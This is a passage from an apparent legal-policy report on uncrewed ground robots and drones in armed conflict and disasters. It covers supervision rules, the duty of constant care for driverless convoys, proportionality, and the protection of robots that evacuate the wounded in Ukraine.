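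The new regulation requires mobile machines that work without constant interaction with an operator to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and an alert when something dangerous is happening. The supervisor can use it only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

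This definition of supervised autonomy is much more specific than any in the military policies. It suits a warehouse or a quarry, where a machine that loses contact can wait for someone to walk over. Concrete in a collapsed building blocks radio signals, and people cannot walk in to reach the robot. A robot that stopped whenever it lost contact with its supervisor would be safe for the people around it but useless to a victim a few metres farther in. Designers could use a cable, as rescuers often do, or argue that the supervisory requirement is not relevant inside an empty void. It is uncertain how regulators will treat that argument, because the regulation has not yet taken effect.

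The regulation also helps with accountability. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A national authority can request the data to check whether the machine complied with the regulation. Separate laws determine whether an injured person can obtain compensation. The US directive requires no such record for an unarmed military carrier.

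### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Searches and damage surveys often need drones to fly farther than their operators can see. In the United States, the Part 107 rules require civilian operators of small drones to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Public agencies can instead fly under their own certificates. In a disaster, the FAA can give firefighters and search teams permission at short notice through a procedure called Special Governmental Interest.

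In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. Part 107 places the main duty on an individual pilot, whereas under the proposal an organisation would appoint an operations supervisor to answer for the whole operation, and flight coordinators to watch the aircraft and intervene when necessary. The coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate, because the software would do most of the flying. The proposal would put public-safety work in a category called civic interest. The White House had asked for a final rule by early 2026. Operators without an approval under a final Part 108 remain subject to the older system of waivers and certificates.

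The proposal fits the change that the Lava battalion's commander described, in which the operator becomes a dispatcher. Its advantage is that it names in advance someone who must answer for a flight that no individual is piloting. But it could also encourage an organisation to assign too many aircraft to one coordinator, so limits on that number would be as important as the job titles.

The EU places most drone flights beyond the pilot's sight in its "specific" category. The operator usually assesses the risks to people on the ground and to other aircraft, then obtains authorisation from the national aviation authority. But EU aviation law generally does not cover aircraft while they carry out search and rescue, firefighting or similar work on behalf of a public authority. National rules govern those flights unless the country chooses to apply the EU's. A fire brigade may therefore fly its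 drone over a flood under national law, while volunteers whom no authority has engaged need authorisation under EU rules to fly the same model there beyond their sight.

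## How does proportionality apply to a robot that attacks no one?

Proportionality means that harm must not be out of scale with whatever it is supposed to achieve. Lawyers use the word for several different tests, and a convoy of driverless supply trucks could raise all of these:

| Test | Who must apply it | What they weigh | Main legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality in attack | Anyone who plans or decides on an attack in war | Expected civilian harm against the military advantage anticipated | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2) of Additional Protocol I |
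| Self-defence between states | A government answering an armed attack | The force of the reply against what it takes to stop the attack | Customary law, alongside Article 51 of the UN Charter |
| Force against individuals | Police, guards, and soldiers doing police work | The force used against the threat that the person poses | Human rights treaties and national criminal law |
| Limits on rights such as privacy | Public authorities | The intrusion against the public purpose | Human rights treaties and data protection law |

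Debates about military robots usually concern proportionality in attack, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". When a robot only carries supplies, the rule mainly binds the enemy who wants to destroy it.

### When is harm an attack?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) follows Article 49 of the Protocol, which defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. A supply truck that accidentally runs over a farmer does not fit this definition, because nobody has directed violence at the enemy. If soldiers rammed an enemy checkpoint with the truck, that would be an attack.

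People sometimes apply the legal test for attacks to delivery vehicles anyway. *Revolutionizing Military Logistics*, a student paper by a Canadian major (Desmarais, 2024), treats a delivery system as lawful if it respects distinction and proportionality and does no disproportionate damage to civilian infrastructure. The test for attacks is quite permissive. Commanders may attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, if they minimise the harm and it is proportionate to the advantage (Wood, 2026, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*). If the same rule governed driving, an army could accept some civilian deaths per delivery, provided that the cargo was important enough.

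### The duty of constant care

Article 57(1) does cover the accident. Under it, "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" in military operations. In the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "military operations" means any movements, manoeuvres and other activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, which clearly includes driving shells to a gun crew.

In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, the law scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja applied the duty to driverless resupply vehicles. In their view, an army must design and use such vehicles with civilians' safety in mind. A ground vehicle should avoid injuring people and damaging buildings, and an aircraft should not crash into a house because it has lost its radio link. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, agrees that the duty covers logistics systems, since they can also kill. He also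 cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. Its drafters took "constant" to mean that nobody planning or carrying out an operation may ever ignore its effects on civilians.

Constant care is a duty to behave diligently, so an army can fulfil it and still have an accident. According to *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, an operation that is riskier for civilians requires more care. For a convoy, someone has to consider who lives along the route, how fast the trucks can safely pass, and when the fewest people will be on the road.

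Lawyers disagree about whether the duty applies only to attacks. Some think it does, because Article 57 is titled "Precautions in attack". Jenks and Liivoja reject this reading in their ICRC article, and they have the better argument. Article 57(1), which contains the duty, refers to military operations, while later paragraphs refer to attacks. It would add very little if it only repeated them. The British military manual also treats "military operations" as the wider term, which includes moving and deploying forces.

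It is less certain that the duty of constant care binds countries outside the treaty. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members that haven't joined it, according to *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024), a paper from Articles of War, a law-of-war site at the US military academy. The duty therefore binds American convoys only if it is also customary law, which applies to every state. In *Algorithms of Care*, also from Articles of War, the legal scholar Asaf Lubin says it definitely is, citing a judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. But he also quotes another specialist, Michael Schmitt, who considers the question open. The judgment dealt with Articles 57 and 58 together, so it does little to clarify what constant care requires of a truck.

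They also disagree about which harms count. Lubin goes well beyond the traditional concern with death, injury and damage by including invasions of privacy. An army that filmed every house along a supply route and stored the pictures carelessly could therefore breach the duty without physically harming anyone. This would be useful protection for villagers, but few governments have explicitly accepted it.

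Jenks and Liivoja suggest that the duty of constant care might require a state to use driverless vehicles it already owns if they became less likely to hit civilians than remotely steered ones. A reader who commented on their ICRC article expected governments to accept a duty to choose the safest vehicle they have, but not a duty to buy better ones. That limit seems sensible, because otherwise improvements in software could make it unlawful for poorer armies to use their existing trucks.

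### A child in the road

Suppose an army sends ten driverless trucks carrying ammunition, water and food to a brigade at the front. The shortest road runs for a kilometre through a village where several hundred people still live. One soldier supervises the convoy remotely. As the third truck passes the school, a child runs out ten metres in front of it.

The outcome depends mainly on the truck's speed. The table assumes that the truck takes half a second to detect the child and start braking, then slows by five metres per second every second, a plausible rate for a heavy vehicle on a dry road.

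| Speed in the village | Distance needed to stop | Speed when it reaches the child | Time to drive one kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 metres | Stops in time | 3 minutes |
| 30 km/h | 11 metres | 12 km/h | 2 minutes |
| 50 km/h | 26 metres | 46 km/h | 1 minute 12 seconds |

At 50 km/h, even a truck whose software detects every child would hit this one hard. Slowing to 20 km/h would delay each truck by less than two minutes. If nobody can explain why saving those two minutes justified the risk, the army has probably not taken constant care. The higher speed might have been justified if Russian-style attack drones were already chasing the convoy, though an explosion next to the school would also endanger the child.

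Crewed convoys also hurry to keep their drivers alive. In Iraq, US convoys often had orders not to stop, because a stationary truck was easy to ambush. That reason does not apply to trucks without crews. The army may still worry about the cargo, and soldiers who are running out of ammunition may die if it arrives late. But the commander should be able to say who needs the delivery and how urgently, and should not simply copy the speed from the rules for crewed convoys.

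Timing also involves a trade-off. Fewer children are on the street at night, but cameras detect less and villagers may not expect traffic. Avoiding the start and end of the school day has almost no downside. Leaving a longer gap between trucks has almost none either, and it helps because a child who has waited for one truck may run out behind it. The army could also tell villagers when to expect the convoy, unless that would reveal the timetable to the enemy.

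The duty of constant care applies well before the trip begins. *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) mainly covers AI that helps to choose targets, where bias could lead an army to misjudge who is a civilian. A driving system can also be biased. If its developers trained it mostly on pictures of adults, it may be worse at detecting children, people in wheelchairs, or someone bent under a load of firewood. An army that never tested for this could not defend itself by showing that the system was safe for the average pedestrian.

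Desmarais expects driverless trucks to be safer for civilians, such as a child who runs in front of one, because machines do not get tired or speed out of fear of an ambush. He quotes Canadian figures for 2021 in which speed was the leading cause of fatal road accidents, at 24.7%, followed by distraction at 19.7%, while fatigue accounted for 3.4%. These figures cover human errors on Canadian roads, so they indicate how much safety could improve, but they are not evidence that driverless trucks would achieve that improvement, because software would make errors of its own on a cratered road with animals on it.

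### An enemy strike on the convoy

An enemy drone operator now spots the trucks. They are lawful targets even though they carry no weapons that can fire and nobody is aboard. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Trucks that supply a brigade meet both conditions. The United States also accepts attacks on "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil whose sale pays for the war, according to Articles of War, while most of its allies consider the link to the fighting too remote.

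The operator must first make sure that these are military trucks, because trucks bringing food to civilians would be protected. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for logistics because of equipment shortages, which makes identification harder for both people and machines. An empty cab makes it even harder, because the operator can't look for a uniform.

The next step is the proportionality test under Article 51(5)(b). Soldiers' deaths do not count as civilian harm, so the effect of removing the crew depends on whether soldiers or civilians would otherwise have been driving.

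| Who is aboard | Civilian harm the attacker must count | Military advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Villagers and their property | Loss of trucks, cargo and trained drivers |
| Civilian contractors | Villagers, their property and, on the usual view, the drivers | Loss of trucks and cargo |
| Nobody | Villagers and their property | Loss of trucks and cargo |

If robots have replaced soldiers, the attacker gains a little less from the strike, so the same number of expected village deaths is slightly harder to justify. If they have replaced civilian contractors, the strike is easier to justify because fewer civilians would die. The villagers' lives carry the same weight in every case, so an operator who fires in the main street because "they're only robots" has ignored the people the rule exists to protect.

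An attack on a truck is disproportionate if a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have expected it to cause excessive civilian harm. No fixed number of civilian deaths is acceptable for destroying a truck. The commander also has to account for foreseeable explosions of the cargo. A small warhead that would only wreck a truck full of flour could set off a truck full of shells and destroy a row of houses.

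Besides proportionality, Article 57(2) requires the attacker to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, even if the expected harm would not be excessive. A drone that can follow the trucks can usually wait the few minutes until they are among empty fields again. Jamming the convoy's radio link might stop it without an explosion, though the attacker would have to consider what a heavy truck does when it loses contact between two houses.

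Desmarais also reports the ethicist Chris Mayer's concern that destroying a robot has less psychological effect than killing a person, so the enemy may look for other targets and put more civilians in danger. This is speculative, and Russian forces evidently still think robots worth attacking, since the Ukrainian robots described earlier are lost in large numbers.

The side that owns the convoy also has duties. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, describes the defender's main task as keeping military objects away from civilian ones. Article 58 requires this "to the maximum extent feasible". It also requires other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations, even if one could argue that a moving truck is not "located" in a village. In any case, the convoy's owner must take constant care in choosing the route.

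Suppose a track goes around the village. Of every ten trucks, the army expects to lose one to drones on the road and three on the exposed track. If each truck carried two soldiers, taking the track would mean four more soldiers in trucks that are hit, and a commander may take that into account when deciding what is feasible. If nobody is aboard, the army loses two more trucks and their loads. That loss still matters, particularly if the brigade is short of ammunition, but it is much harder to call the detour infeasible. Removing the crew therefore tends to increase the army's obligations to the village.

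It would be worse to choose the village in the hope that the enemy would hesitate to fire there. Article 51(7) forbids using civilians to shield military objectives. The attacker would still have its duties toward civilians under Article 51(8), so the villagers would stay protected even though their own army had misused them.

### Looters at a stalled truck

The seventh truck breaks down at the edge of the village, and about twenty people start carrying off food and water. The supervisor sees them on camera. Guards are ten minutes away, and an armed drone is overhead.

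The drone may not fire at the looters just because the truck is military. They are civilians, and civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance gives the theft of military equipment for private use as an example of conduct that does not qualify. That example does not cover someone who unloads mortar rounds for the enemy. The United States defines direct participation more broadly and, according to Articles of War, includes acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an adversary's ability to fight. A family taking flour home is clearly not participating directly under either definition.

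This makes the looting a police matter, even though soldiers are dealing with it. Under the UN's 1990 *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, officials may shoot to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Europe's main human rights treaty, allows lethal force only when absolutely necessary to defend a person from unlawful violence, make a lawful arrest or put down a riot, and not to protect property. Governments disagree about how far such treaties bind their armies abroad during heavy fighting, but there is much less doubt when an army is guarding a truck in a village it controls.

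Self-defence does not justify force here either, because there is no one at the truck to defend. If a crowd tried to drag a trapped driver or a wounded soldier out of the truck, guards could use force to save him. An army that replaces the driver with software loses that justification, but it has no reason to regret this because it has also removed the danger.

Guards who reach the truck can protect it by ordering people away, blocking the doors and arresting those who refuse, using limited physical force if necessary. US military policy also allows deadly force to protect certain property, including weapons and ammunition that would threaten lives in the wrong hands. That exception exists because of the danger to people, so it might cover a truck carrying portable missiles but would not cover an empty robot, however expensive.

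Article 31 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, seems to go further. It allows someone accused of a war crime to argue that they were defending property essential to a military mission, but only if the property faced an imminent and unlawful use of force and the response was proportionate to the danger. The defence is available only at trial and gives nobody advance permission to shoot. Judges seem very unlikely to accept that killing a villager to protect a truck was proportionate.

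Less obvious uses of force deserve the same scrutiny. If the supervisor drives the truck away while people are hanging from its sides, someone may fall under the wheels. Blowing up the truck remotely to keep it from the enemy could kill everyone around it. Lawyers could argue about whether an army that destroys its own truck has carried out an "attack", but the army would hardly have taken constant care. The better options are a loudspeaker, strong locks and a willingness to lose the food, since an army that sends unguarded trucks through hungry villages should expect some losses.

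### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

Governments have had to decide how much force the loss of an uncrewed machine justifies. On 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth well over $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets and then called them off. He wrote the next day that a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

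Iran made a similar distinction. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force that fired the missile, said that a US patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that his men had chosen not to shoot at it. Trump later called that a wise decision.

Trump was applying, at least loosely, the test for self-defence between states. Many lawyers take this test to measure how much force is needed to stop the attack and prevent another. On that view, a strike on the missile battery could be proportionate even if it killed more people than the original attack. Trump instead compared the harm on each side. The International Court of Justice gave some support to that approach in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. It found a large US naval operation against Iran disproportionate as a response to the mining of one warship, and mentioned that the ship had not sunk and nobody had died.

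The incident is fairly good evidence that governments value even expensive uncrewed craft far less than crewed ones, but weaker evidence of a legal rule. Trump did not say that the law obliged him to stop, he had approved the strikes knowing that the drone was uncrewed, and he may have had other reasons for avoiding a war. Officials also told reporters that the United States had responded with a cyberattack on Iranian military systems. In March 2023, when the United States lost a Reaper drone after a Russian fighter collided with it over the Black Sea, Washington protested but did not respond with force.

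The convoy incident matters mostly if the two states are not yet at war. If a neighbouring state destroyed ten empty trucks at the border, the state that owned them would struggle to justify a response expected to kill dozens of people. Once the two states are at war, each strike has to satisfy the rules on attacks, but the two sides' losses do not have to match.

### The same trucks after a flood

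Now suppose that there is no war, and the ten trucks are bringing drinking water, blankets and medicine to a flooded town. The law of armed conflict does not apply, so there is no military advantage that could justify incidental deaths. The trucks fall under ordinary traffic and safety law, and the authorities that send them must respect people's right to life.

Emergencies justify some extra risk. German road law, for example, exempts fire brigades and disaster services from traffic rules when their task urgently requires it, but only with due regard for public safety. This amounts to a proportionality test. Delivering blankets two minutes late does no harm, so the trucks should pass the village at 20 km/h. Insulin for a patient who is about to run out might justify going faster on an empty stretch, but not past a crowd. The EU AI Act scales oversight to a system's general level of risk,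 so the convoy's planners still have to make this judgement for each delivery.

Floods also create dangers that a normal delivery does not. The only dry road may be full of people walking to safety with children and animals. Water can hide a washed-out edge, and a heavy truck can push a wave into houses that had stayed dry. These people have not agreed to take a risk for the town further on. A person walking ahead of the first truck may protect them more than better software would, and would barely delay the convoy at that speed.

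In a collapsed building, the bystander at risk may also be the person the robot is trying to help. CRASAR warns that a heavy robot can set off a second collapse, which would endanger survivors underneath. A team might accept that risk if it hears someone whose air is running out and nothing else can reach them, but it should not do so just to get a better picture of an area that a lighter robot could search.

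A robot's cameras can also intrude on people's privacy. The robot has to film to avoid people and find survivors, who may be half-dressed, badly hurt or dying, and in no state to consent. Rescuing them easily justifies the filming, but showing the footage to others is harder to justify. In *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), street cameras had filmed a man with a knife shortly after he tried to kill himself. The operator alerted the police, who helped him, and he did not complain about that. But the local council later released the pictures to the media without properly hiding his face. The European Court of Human Rights found that releasing them was a disproportionate interference with his private life.

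A rescue service can apply the same distinction. The operator and the doctors need a live picture, and structural engineers may need recordings of the rubble. Journalists and the robot's manufacturer rarely need to see a survivor's face. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But deleting all the footage immediately would be a mistake, because if the robot injured someone or drove past a victim, the footage may be the only good evidence of what happened, and the family may ask for it. A service could keep a sealed copy for a fixed period, blur faces in any version it uses for training, and name the person who decides who may see the original.

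## Does the law protect robots that carry the wounded, and must armies use them?

A wounded soldier is legally protected from attack wherever he is, including on a robot. The robot itself is protected only if its army has set it aside for medical work, but many of the robots that bring back casualties in Ukraine also carry ammunition. The main rules come from the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which deals with wounded and sick soldiers on land and binds every state. They apply only in armed conflict, so they do not cover a robot that pulls someone out of a flooded house in peacetime.

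### The rules of 1949 and 1977

Article 12 of the Convention requires armies to respect and protect wounded soldiers "in all circumstances", whichever side they fought on. Respecting them means not attacking or mistreating them, and protecting them means actively defending them from harm, which on a broad reading includes natural hazards and the effects of their injuries. Article 15 also requires the parties to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded without delay, and on land this duty applies at all times.

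Under Additional Protocol I, a person counts as wounded if they need medical care and refrain from any act of hostility (Gillard, 2026, *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*). The injury doesn't have to be severe, so a soldier who lies still with a broken ankle qualifies. Someone who keeps firing doesn't qualify, even if he is dying.

Article 24 protects people who do only medical work, such as army doctors and full-time stretcher-bearers. Article 25 protects soldiers with other jobs who are specially trained as auxiliary orderlies or stretcher-bearers, but only if they are doing medical work when they meet the enemy. Article 35 gives vehicles that carry the wounded the same protection as a field hospital. Article 36 sets separate, stricter rules for aircraft.

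Under Article 39, the medical service marks its equipment with the distinctive emblem (a red cross, red crescent or red crystal). The emblem only makes the protection visible, so an attacker who knows that an unmarked vehicle is an ambulance still must not fire at it. But a drone pilot with five seconds to decide might not realize that it is an ambulance.

According to the ICRC, a medical transport under the Protocol can be military or civilian, and permanent or temporary, but it must be "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and under the control of a competent authority.

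### Ammunition out, a casualty back

Few of Ukraine's supply robots are assigned exclusively to medical transport. A unit called Cerberus both delivers ammunition and evacuates casualties near Lyman (Military Times, 2026). In September 2026 another brigade, K-2, sent a robot that usually hauls ammunition to fetch civilians whom a Russian drone had wounded in their house (Mukhina, 2026, *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*). The Third Army Corps carried out more than 18,000 robot missions in a year and evacuated just over 600 wounded soldiers, about one for every 30 missions (Kohanets, *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*).

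A robot carrying shells to the front is clearly a lawful target. Its status on the way back, with a casualty aboard, is less clear. The Protocol allows temporary medical transports if they do only medical work for the whole assigned period, and it sets no minimum length for that period. A commander could therefore assign the robot to medical work for the return trip alone, and have the crew unload any remaining ammunition and fit a removable emblem.

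The treaty's wording permits short medical assignments, and the better view is that a real one counts. Someone with authority has to order it, and the robot must do nothing else until the trip ends. The objection is that an enemy who watched the robot deliver shells an hour ago has no reason to trust the emblem. Armies would also be tempted to put a casualty on every returning supply robot if that were enough to make it immune.

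A crew that straps a wounded man to the nearest supply robot has not reserved that robot for medical use. This is casualty evacuation, and the robot remains a lawful target. Crimes of War, an educational website, reaches a similar conclusion about a Mi-17 helicopter that carried casualties among other loads. It notes that having wounded people aboard does not by itself entitle a transport to protection.

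Ukraine also has units whose robots could meet the definition. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Pulls Off Six Drone-Led Evacuations in 24 Hours on the Frontline* that the First Separate Medical Battalion carried out six robot evacuations in one day. If the battalion uses those robots only for medical work, the law protects them even when they are driving out empty.

| What the robot is doing | May the enemy attack the robot? | May the enemy attack the patient? |
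|---|---|---|
| Carrying shells forward | Yes | No patient aboard |
| Bringing back a casualty with no medical assignment | Yes in principle, but see below | No |
| Bringing back a casualty under a real temporary assignment | No, on the better view | No |
| Driving out empty for a medical unit that uses it for nothing else | No | No patient aboard |
| Doing medical work while sending targets to the artillery | Yes, normally after a warning | No |

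### The patient on a robot that is a lawful target

In some cases in the table, the law allows an attack on the robot but not on its patient. An attacker would find this distinction hard to apply in practice, because the patient often lies on an open deck less than two metres long, and a drone's warhead can't destroy the deck without harming him.

Lawyers disagree about how to treat incidental harm to wounded soldiers. The rule on proportionality in attack refers only to civilians. The ICRC argues that attackers must count wounded soldiers as well, since it would be strange to give them less protection than healthy civilians. The Pentagon's law of war manual leaves them out of the proportionality test but requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them. *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* examines this dispute, starting from the agreed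 point that wounded soldiers must not be targeted.

The disagreement matters less for a patient on a robot than for one in a tent near an artillery battery. A pilot who can see a man on the robot knows that an attack will probably kill him, and would lose little by waiting until the robot has unloaded. Attacking anyway is very hard to distinguish from attacking the man. Civilian patients, like those in the K-2 evacuation, count in the proportionality test on any view.

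### The camera and the person watching it

Every remotely steered robot needs a camera, and a camera pointed at a battlefield collects military information. Rego (2026), in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, points out that this is true even of a medical drone flown with peaceful intentions. He proposes that armies limit such machines to aid and rescue, mark them, and otherwise accept that the enemy may destroy them.

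Under the Convention, a medical unit loses its protection if its side uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties, and normally only after a warning has been ignored. Passing the position of an enemy gun to the artillery is such an act, but watching the road for craters is not. Article 28 of the Protocol makes much the same distinction for medical aircraft, which may not gather or transmit intelligence but may carry equipment meant solely for navigation, communication or identification.

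An army that wanted protection for its ground robots could follow the same rule and send the video only to the evacuation crew. Its commanders would then lose the live video, and Ukrainian commanders like robots partly because that video adds to a shared view of the battle. A robot that supplies it to them while carrying a patient is unlikely to qualify for medical status.

Gillard recommends that armies consider other responses before attacking a misused ambulance, such as stopping it and removing the weapons. Soldiers can do this at a checkpoint, but rarely between two front lines. They could also jam a robot ambulance, but that could leave the patient lying in the open.

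Operators have a similar problem. The chief of staff of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Military Times that their doctrine covers strikes, mine-laying, supply and evacuation of the wounded. An operator who both bombs trenches and evacuates casualties does not work exclusively in medicine, so Article 24 does not apply. Article 25 might, if he has the special training it requires and is running an evacuation when the enemy reaches him. But its drafters were thinking of stretcher-bearers, whose work anyone could see. A robot's operator may be in a cellar several kilometres away, and an enemy who locates his antenna can't tell what kind of mission he is on.

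Rego suggests that medical units should have their own operators, who never carry out strikes or reconnaissance. These operators would have full protection. Operators with both roles would have no special protection, and he thinks armies should accept this in exchange for the efficiency of combining the roles. His proposal fits the existing law well, because the ICRC counts people who operate medical transports as medical personnel. The choice also affects how operators are treated if captured, since full-time medical staff are not prisoners of war and must be released unless they are needed to treat prisoners, while auxiliaries become prisoners like other soldiers.

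### Evacuation by air

In October 2026, Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade flew a wounded soldier out with a heavy six-rotor drone. Ground robots could not reach him because of mines and Russian drones, according to *This is a historic event* (Mukhina, 2026). *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the flight would be a world first.

Aircraft have weaker protection than ground vehicles. Under Article 36, the enemy must respect a medical aircraft only while it flies at heights, at times and on routes that both sides have agreed. The ICRC (2022) notes that the Fourth Geneva Convention sets the same condition for aircraft carrying wounded civilians and requires these aircraft to land when ordered to.

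The Protocol relaxed this rule. A medical aircraft needs no agreement to fly over territory its own side controls. Near the front, an aircraft without one flies at its own risk, but an enemy who recognises it as medical must still respect it. The enemy is unlikely to recognise a heavy drone as medical. Bidochko reports that similar aircraft deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions, so a Russian gunner who sees one will probably assume it is carrying supplies.

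### Strikes on evacuation robots in Ukraine

Russian forces often attack these robots, though the evidence for a deliberate campaign against them is mixed. Maksym Shtrul, who commands a company of the First Separate Medical Battalion, described one evacuation robot attacked by about 15 first-person-view drones as well as artillery. In one of the first large operations of this kind, his side used around four robots to bring out a single soldier. But according to Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Shtrul also said that it would be inaccurate to say Russia systematically hunts robots, and that its forces try to hit anything that moves.

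Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s frontline is place where humans can’t survive alone* makes the stronger claim that Russia deliberately targets medical evacuation vehicles and the points where medics stabilise patients. A Russian marine medic made a similar accusation in July 2026, saying that Ukrainian drones had twice tried to destroy his team's evacuation vehicle, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Each of these accounts comes from one of the warring sides. Shtrul's is the most credible on intent, since he had reason to accuse the enemy of deliberately targeting his robots and declined to.

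His description would not excuse the attackers, because an army that fires at anything that moves, without trying to identify it, breaks the rule on distinguishing military targets from protected people and objects. Still, many individual strikes on robots are probably lawful. When a drone hit the Bizon robot during the 12-hour evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026, the strike's legality depended on whether the army used that robot only for medical work and whether the pilot could see a casualty aboard. Ukraine lost six other robots before a seventh brought back the soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. Those six had not reached him, so they were lawful targets unless they were medical transports, even though they were on a rescue.

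In practice, concealment protects these robots better than the Convention does. Shtrul says they are harder to see than large vehicles, easier to hide under trees, and harder for thermal cameras to detect because they give off less heat.

People still face danger when robots carry the wounded. One soldier's lower leg was nearly severed, and his comrades had to carry him to the robot on a stretcher under fire. Shtrul's missions also need a medic in contact with the casualty and engineers who can help if the robot gets stuck. The casualty can get little treatment on the way, so the robot may have to stop at another position if the casualty gets worse.

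### Must an army send a robot for a wounded enemy?

Armies have good reasons to buy evacuation robots for their own soldiers. *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation* (2024), from the US defence information centre HDIAC, predicts that a large war would produce overwhelming numbers of casualties while enemy air defences kept medical aircraft away. Rego asks whether the same robots change an army's duties to the enemy's wounded.

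His argument starts from Articles 12 and 15, which make no exception for enemies. In practice, he writes, officers often leave enemy wounded behind because a rescue could kill four stretcher-bearers who could otherwise have saved other people. He describes rescue as a duty that holds until the risk becomes unacceptable. An army that sends a robot instead risks about $35,000 worth of equipment and perhaps reveals something about its movements, so danger to rescuers becomes a much weaker excuse for leaving the wounded behind.

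Rego is too harsh when he says the old practice contradicts the Conventions. "All possible measures" has never required medics to walk into near-certain death, and the ICRC's commentary accepts that they need not take disproportionate risks. But this correction helps his argument. If danger limits which measures are possible, a machine that reduces the danger makes more measures possible, and the duty grows without any change to the treaty.

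Cost is a more serious difficulty. The $34,000 that Rego cites is the price of one robot, and a rescue may use up several. A Ukrainian officer has said that in some conditions four robots out of five never arrive. If every failure destroys a robot, an army would lose four on average, worth about $136,000, for each one that reached the casualty. That excludes losses on the trip back, which is also risky. In easier conditions, where a robot survives three or four missions, the cost is nearer $10,000 per mission.

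Rego replies that the drafters knew rescue was expensive and did not treat expense as an exception. That is true of the text, but a commander can only send a robot that is available. If his only working robot is due to take water and ammunition to a position that may otherwise fall, sending it for an enemy casualty instead could get his own soldiers killed. He could reasonably say that the rescue is not possible at that moment, but this would be much less reasonable on a quiet day with three robots idle.

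The argument is strongest for robots that are already in the field. Most of Ukraine's robot missions deliver cargo, so many robots presumably drive back empty. If one passes a wounded Russian who can crawl aboard, stopping exposes the robot for only a few more minutes. But the operator has to consider whether the man is armed, and someone must search him and take him prisoner when the robot arrives. The February 2026 report from which Rego takes his price describes a similar case, in which a robot helped a wounded Ukrainian soldier get out together with a Russian prisoner.

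So an army that has a suitable robot nearby, and no urgent need for it elsewhere, should send it. The Convention does not clearly oblige a state to buy robots for this purpose, although Rego wants military planners to budget for them. An army that buys robots to rescue its own wounded would struggle to justify never planning to use any of them for the enemy's wounded. The ICRC states that only medical reasons, not nationality, justify giving one patient priority over another.

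### Should an evacuation robot carry a gun?

Medics may carry weapons, generally understood to mean small personal arms, without losing their protection. They may fire only to defend themselves or their patients against an unlawful attack. They may not fire to avoid capture or to stop enemy soldiers from checking that they are medics.

Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, argues that evacuation robots should have small arms too. She assumes the robot's software would decide when to fire. One objection is that a robot has no life to defend. Retter answers that the Convention also protects an empty ambulance, because someone will need it later, and that a robot that survives an attack can fetch the next casualty. Her stronger argument is that the patient has a right to life and may be unable to defend himself, and that a human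 medic beside him would be allowed to shoot.

Retter's safeguards rely on a robot being able to wait before it uses force. It could hold its fire until someone shot at it, and place itself between the attacker and the patient. It would warn people through a loudspeaker and try non-lethal means first. The software would have to determine with a high degree of certainty that the attack was unlawful. Officials, commanders or developers would have to accept responsibility in advance, and if nobody was willing, the army should not deploy the robot. The rules would also apply to soldiers on the robot's own side who attacked a patient, which she admits might discourage armies from using the robots.

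She does not think the technology is ready. Soldiers approaching to capture the robot may look much like soldiers approaching to attack it, and battlefield noise makes speech hard to interpret. A wrong shot could kill someone acting lawfully and cause the robot to lose its protection. Until developers solve this, she prefers unarmed robots or human medics.

Ukraine's experience weakens the case further. A rifle is no use against artillery and little use against 15 drones. A robot may be able to withstand bullets while it confirms the attacker's intentions, but the first warhead could kill a patient on its open deck. A gun would also make a medical robot look like a combat robot. In July 2026 Ukraine landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, and a Russian pilot would have trouble telling such a machine from an armed ambulance.

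The legal permission is also uncertain. It covers weapons that medical personnel carry, and Retter acknowledges that Article 35 does not expressly allow armed transports. In the United States, the army would also need senior approval for a gun that selected and shot people by itself.

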